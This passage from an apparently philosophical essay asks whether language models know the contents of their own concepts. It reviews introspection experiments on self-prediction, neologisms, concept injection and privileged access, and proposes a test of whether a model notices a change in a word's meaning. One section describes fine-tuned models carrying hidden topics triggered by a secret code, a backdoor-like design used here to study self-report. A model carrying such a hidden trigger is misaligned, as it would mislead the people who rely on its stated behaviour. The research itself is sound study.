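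But the model probably has more evidence than Sita. It can generate a description of what endive looks like and how people cook it. If that description matches the British one, and the model also has information about how usage differs between the two countries, it can infer that "endive" now stands for the British plant without inspecting a vegetable or consulting anyone. In this respect it is more like Jackman's Bert than like Oscar, who would describe water and twater in the same way.

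The inference can go wrong if the fine-tuning has changed the word's reference but left some of the old descriptions in place. It also relies on what the model would say to determine what the model thinks, so it lacks the directness that Burge and Gibbons claim for self-knowledge. And it works only if retraining has left a difference in those descriptions. If the model learned from one of the twin corpora, or if only its users changed, it would describe endive, or water, exactly as its twin does. Hearing about the possible difference would then give it a reason for doubt but no way to settle the doubt from within.

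A model could avoid some of the difficulty by announcing that, for the rest of the conversation, it will use "endive" for the plant that Americans call by that name. It could then know which rule its word follows without knowing which plant its training had attached to the word. But the announcement doesn't settle what the model was thinking when it wrote its earlier answers. Unless something outside the conversation records the new rule, the model will also lack it in the next conversation, where it will have no reason to doubt its old use of the word.

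## What experiments show about models' reports on their trained concepts

If a retrained model makes a true statement about what it means by "endive", the statement may be true only by luck. Testing this requires measuring how often models are right about themselves and what their accuracy depends on. Such experiments can't show that a model has beliefs. If it does, they may show that it knows what one of its words or thoughts is about, or that it has comparative knowledge and can tell whether two of them are about the same thing. But they may show only that the model is good at predicting its own output, which requires neither kind of knowledge.

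### Models that predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can predict it. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if asked to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". Then they had it complete the phrase. If it wrote "Fuji", the right prediction was "u". The model had to predict without writing out its reasoning.

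Before training, models did little better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer, and GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of questions held back from training. They fine-tuned a second model on as many examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Extra training data did little to close the gap.

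A further experiment is closer to Oscar's case. The researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 samples of another model's behaviour. This changed how it answered other questions too, but the new samples contained no questions about its own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

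In Binder and colleagues' experiment, the model's predictions about itself partly followed a change that nobody had described to it. Falvey and Owens's defence of Oscar relies on a similar pattern, since they hold that his judgment about his thought would have changed if the thought had. The experiment tested reliable self-prediction, but not comparative knowledge, because nobody asked the model whether it had changed. It also did not test knowledge of content, because the second letter of "Fuji" is "u" whatever the word refers to, and a model trained on Twin Earth's texts could do just as well.

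The models failed to predict features of long pieces they would write, such as the name of a story's main character. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out the start of its answer and then reporting a property of it. This would explain the failures with long outputs, because a model can't work out a whole story before it produces a word.

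### Explaining a new word

A more direct way to test knowledge of content is to teach a model a word and ask it what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added new words to the model's vocabulary and trained only their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words at the start of the computation. Each training example used a new word to request a certain kind of answer, then gave an answer of that kind. The answers were wrong for one word, flattering for another and a single sentence long for a third. No example explained what the word meant.

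The method worked well. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while answers in the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. When a request included the new word, the average length moved 98 per cent of the way from 42.9 to 1.2. Across seven such words, the average shift towards the training examples was 92 per cent.

Gemma could also say something about what the words meant. It described the answers that went with the wrong-answer word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To test such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma a dozen questions for each word and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into an instruction. They then replaced the word with the instruction and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. On average, the instructions had 83 per cent of the intended effect. The lowest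 figure was 32 per cent, for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often. The one-word synonyms that Gemma offered most often had only 25 per cent of the effect.

This experiment comes closer to testing knowledge of a content than self-prediction does. But the questions also asked Gemma to answer in the relevant way, so it could display the behaviour while describing it. If someone asks what a terse answer is and gets the reply "Short", the reply's length is as good a clue as its meaning. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes used such clues, since Gemma's replies about the "like" word may have contained "like" more often.

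The check also measures a word's effect on the model's answers, not its meaning. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. "Lack" doesn't mean "brief" in English, but when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Philosophers who identify content with causal role could say Gemma had found a real synonym. An externalist who thinks "lack" gets its meaning from English speakers could say Gemma misunderstands the word, much as Burge's patient misunderstands "arthritis".

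The check also couldn't distinguish a word for water from a word for twater, because a description such as "the clear liquid in lakes and taps" would work equally well for both. It can show at most that Gemma distinguishes a word for short answers from a word for flattering ones, just as Ruth can distinguish her thoughts about water from her thoughts about gin.

### Describing one's own retraining

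Fine-tuning can also give a model a habit without giving it a word for the habit. Lederman and Mahowald report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Hewitt and colleagues point out that these descriptions mostly came in a fixed format or consisted of a higher probability for a word the researchers had chosen, such as "risky". The finding is evidence that a model can describe a trait it has learned, but not evidence of comparative knowledge, because a model can describe itself as risk-seeking without knowing whether it was more cautious before.

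In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what fine-tuning had done to them. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with its own hidden topic. One version brought American basketball into its answers, but only when the user's message began with a certain code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could add to any version so that it would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" They used 4,660 versions for this training and kept 100 for testing.

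A judge model marked the answers on a five-point scale. With the adapter, versions of Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on average, compared with 1.21 on the same question without it. For Gemma3-4B the scores were 4.82 and 1.12. The low scores without the adapter suggest that the ability Betley and colleagues found does not extend to habits as well hidden as these. In a second experiment, the researchers trained each version on 100 invented news stories about a single event, then used an adapter trained for this task to make it produce the headline. The average scores were 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

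Goel and colleagues define the task as answering questions about the differences between a model and its fine-tuned version, but a model could answer correctly without comparing the two. The adapted model has no access to the original, and it may simply report whatever topic stands out in its present state. That answer will be right because every version in the experiment had a newly trained topic. Similarly, a man who can't stop talking about basketball could guess that somebody had trained him to, even if he didn't remember ever being different. To test comparison, the researchers would have needed to include versions whose favourite topic had stayed the same through fine-tuning, and ask whether it had changed.

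It is also debatable whether the fine-tuned model knows its topic or only the combination of model and adapter does. Other people built and attached the adapter, as they did Nora's device. A process reliabilist can accept that origin, but has to decide how broadly to describe the process. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter for hidden topics scored only 1.25 on the news stories, and the adapter for news scored 1.22 on the hidden topics. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret codes instead of the topics, the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. The process is therefore reliable if described as "reporting hidden topics", but not if described as "reporting the effects of fine-tuning".

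### Naming an inserted concept

In these experiments, researchers changed what a model had learned and looked at what it said. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, while it was answering. He first recorded the activations when the model was asked to talk about a certain word, subtracted its average activations for other words, and treated the remainder as a representation of the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, added this pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

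Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey chose the best place and strength for the injection. A trial counted as a success if the model said that it noticed a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice a thought. Injections also did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 injections produced a response suggesting that it was aware of the injected concept.

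The naming part of this task tests knowledge of content, since the model has to report what a particular state is about. The model's errors also show that Burge's guarantee helps little here. If a model judges "I am thinking about apples" and the judgment contains a thought about apples, it is true of that thought. But the researcher asked about a state he had produced himself, which may have been about volcanoes.

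Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent responses, Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections and Llama up to 31.7 per cent, depending on the stage of the computation at which the concept was injected. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time, and Llama at most 12.9 per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" in 74.8 per cent of cases.

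The researchers concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Two further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model detected about as many injections as before. However, at the later stages of the computation, it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in Qwen's answers than wrong ones. This suggests that the injection gradually pushes the model towards talking about the concept, and that the model doesn't recognise the concept when it notices something odd.

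If they are right, these models notice a disturbance but are usually wrong about its content. This is nearly the opposite of Oscar's position, since he is right about what he is thinking but doesn't notice when his thoughts change. Noticing a disturbance still isn't comparative knowledge, because a person can notice that he feels strange without knowing whether any two of his thoughts have the same content.

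Even the detection may be less impressive than it looks. At many stages of the computation, Qwen said yes about as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection. In one of the settings where its reports about itself seemed most trustworthy, it said in 29 per cent of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think Qwen has some ability to introspect, because it detected injections more often than that.

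In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported such prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers gave them a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore be sensitive to anything unusual, whether in the prompt or in their activations.

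Singh and colleagues do not claim that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that another model, Qwen-32B, detected an injection even though it affected only how the model processed an earlier part of the conversation. The paper does not show whether these signs would distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt.

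Another of Lindsey's experiments tests reports about a past state, which Burge's guarantee does not cover. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say that it had intended the word. So the model's answer seems to draw on its earlier activations, and not only on whether the word fits the conversation. The injection also makes the model wrong about its own past, since the researcher chose the word. A reliabilist could count the model's ordinary reports of this kind as knowledge if they are usually right without interference.

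### Whether an outsider could do as well

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that an accurate report caused by the internal state it describes is not necessarily introspection. They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, which counted any such report as introspection. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and the fever helped cause it, but he has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have learned about the fever the same way.

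They propose a stricter standard, privileged self-access, under which a system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The system doesn't have to be infallible. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough time and equipment might be able to work out everything about a model.

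To illustrate the difference, Song and colleagues tested reports about sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The earlier paper described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly said whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called the temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second study, a model judging its own temperature did no better than a different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence, and neither beat random guessing.

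These results show that a model can seem to report an internal setting when it is only judging its own prose. But temperature is a poor test case, because it is applied only after the network has computed how probable each next word is. No earlier state in the network records the setting, so the model would have to infer it from the text it has already written. The study therefore provides little evidence about states that do exist inside the network, such as whatever represents endive while a model writes a recipe. Song and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged self-access in larger, fine-tuned models.

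Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments on internal states. In one of these, researchers measured a model's activations while it read short descriptions of people's actions, used the measurement to give each description one of two labels, and showed the model some of the labelled examples. The model could then label new descriptions fairly accurately, but a simple classifier that used only the words did as well or better, so the model's accuracy is not good evidence that it was monitoring its activations. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on a measurement unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label.

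The earlier paper, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, left privileged access out of its definition of introspection because philosophers disagree about whether even people have it, and the definition was meant not to depend on settling this. Someone who thinks, like Ryle, that people learn about their own minds largely by observing themselves can accept that a model introspects when it reads its own text. Singh and colleagues instead require more than privileged access. They argue that every computation in a model uses its internal states, so to introspect, a model must also represent those states *as* its own, and that success at a task cannot show that it does.

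The word "privileged" here covers both knowing oneself better than others do and knowing oneself in a different way than others do, which is called peculiar access. Song and colleagues ask for a more reliable process, which is a form of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) mainly concerns peculiar access when it gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. Singh and colleagues likewise require that a report depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain.

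If an outsider is as accurate about a model as the model itself is, that is direct evidence against the claim that the model knows itself *better* than others do. It also refutes Gertler's view, if that view is extended to models. But it is only indirect evidence against the claim that the model knows itself in a *different way*, because the two may be relying on the same clues, or the outsider may have found another method that works just as well, as Nora did.

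Comparing their mistakes could show which is more likely. Suppose a model and an outsider each answer 80 of 100 questions about the model correctly. If their successes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on about 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 100). If both are right on 79, they are probably using the same clues, unless those questions were easy by any method.

A plain reliabilist doesn't need this comparison to decide whether the model knows something, because on process reliabilism only the reliability of the model's own process matters. If a model is right about its "endive" thoughts 95 per cent of the time, and an outsider who reads its recipes is also right 95 per cent of the time, both can know what the model is thinking about. The reliabilist would still deny that the models in the temperature study knew their own settings, but the reason would be that they did no better than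 guessing, not that another model did equally well.

The outsider can still help a reliabilist find out which process the model uses. If a model judges its temperature by how wild a sentence sounds, its accuracy will drop sharply when someone asks for a wild sentence at a low temperature. Similarly, a model that works out which plant it means by "endive" from the recipe it has just written may fail when the recipe could suit either plant. If an outsider succeeds and fails in the same cases as the model, the reliabilist has a reason to expect such failures.

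The comparison also bears on whether the model has armchair knowledge. A model that learns what it is thinking by interpreting its own output knows it by inference from evidence, as the patient with the thermometer knows that he has a fever. That may be knowledge, but it isn't the direct self-knowledge that Burge and Gibbons defend. In October 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still described it as debated whether language models have privileged access, and its results did not settle the question for models without special fine-tuning. The paper suggests training a separate model to predict the first model's reports, much as Binder and colleagues had done for behaviour.

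### A test of sameness

None of these experiments asks a model whether a word means the same as it did in an earlier version of the model. Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour but didn't ask it about the change. Goel and colleagues asked about the change but included no cases in which the answer should have been that nothing relevant had changed. Combining parts of their designs would give a test of comparative knowledge:

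1. **Two fine-tunes.** Start with a model that uses "endive" for the American plant. Fine-tune one copy on British text that uses the word for the other plant. Fine-tune a second copy on the same amount of text, with the same spelling and subjects, that keeps the American use.
2. **Matched prompts.** Ask both copies the same questions. Tell each that engineers have retrained it, but not on what, and leave out any recipe or spelling that would give the answer away.
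3. **A report of content.** Ask each copy to choose the description that fits its present word, and check the choice against how it uses the word in other tasks.
4. **A judgment of sameness.** Ask each copy whether the word stands for the same plant as it did before the retraining.
5. **A second model.** Train a different model on as many examples of the copies' answers, and see whether it can predict the correct reports and judgments equally well.

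The second copy matters because a model that always answered "different" would otherwise get full marks. Suppose researchers repeated the test with 100 words, giving 200 judgments, half of them about words that had changed. A model that always said "same", as Oscar would, would get 100 right. If it also chose the right description 180 times out of 200, it would fit Falvey and Owens's account of Oscar, since it would usually be right about its contents but unable to compare them. If the tested model instead got 170 of the 200 judgments right, it would seem to have the comparative knowledge that Oscar lacks. Researchers could then use the second model's score to assess whether this knowledge depended on anything an outsider could not see.

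A high score could still come from general knowledge. A model that describes the British plant and knows that Americans use the word differently might infer that somebody had retrained it on British text. Researchers could prevent this by using invented words, but then the retrained model might retain no trace of the old use to compare with the new one.

Researchers could solve this problem by giving the model its old content back, like handing the man in Bartholain's curtain shop a piece of his carpet. Nobody can do this with Oscar's old thought, but Hewitt and colleagues' method changes only a word's embedding, so researchers could save the original embedding and put it back into the same model as a separate word. They could then ask the model whether the two words stand for the same thing. If it still couldn't say, the failure would have some cause other than poor memory.

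But this version tests whether the model can compare two words it is given, so success would not show that it could notice a change on its own. None of these versions would work for the twin corpora, which give neither model any difference to detect.

Researchers also need to word the question about sameness carefully. Hao and Ho told models that an identical copy of them was running elsewhere and asked whether that copy was them. Before fine-tuning, the models answered yes in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. After fine-tuning on statements that "I" refers to the model's weights, they answered yes in 70 per cent, and after fine-tuning on statements that "I" refers to a single running process, they never did. The answers differed because the fine-tuning had changed what the models counted as themselves, not because they had learned anything new about the copy. If researchers asked a retrained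 model whether *it* still meant the same thing by "endive", it might answer no only because it had learned not to count its earlier version as itself. A better question would be whether "endive" stands for the same plant in sentences from before and after the retraining.
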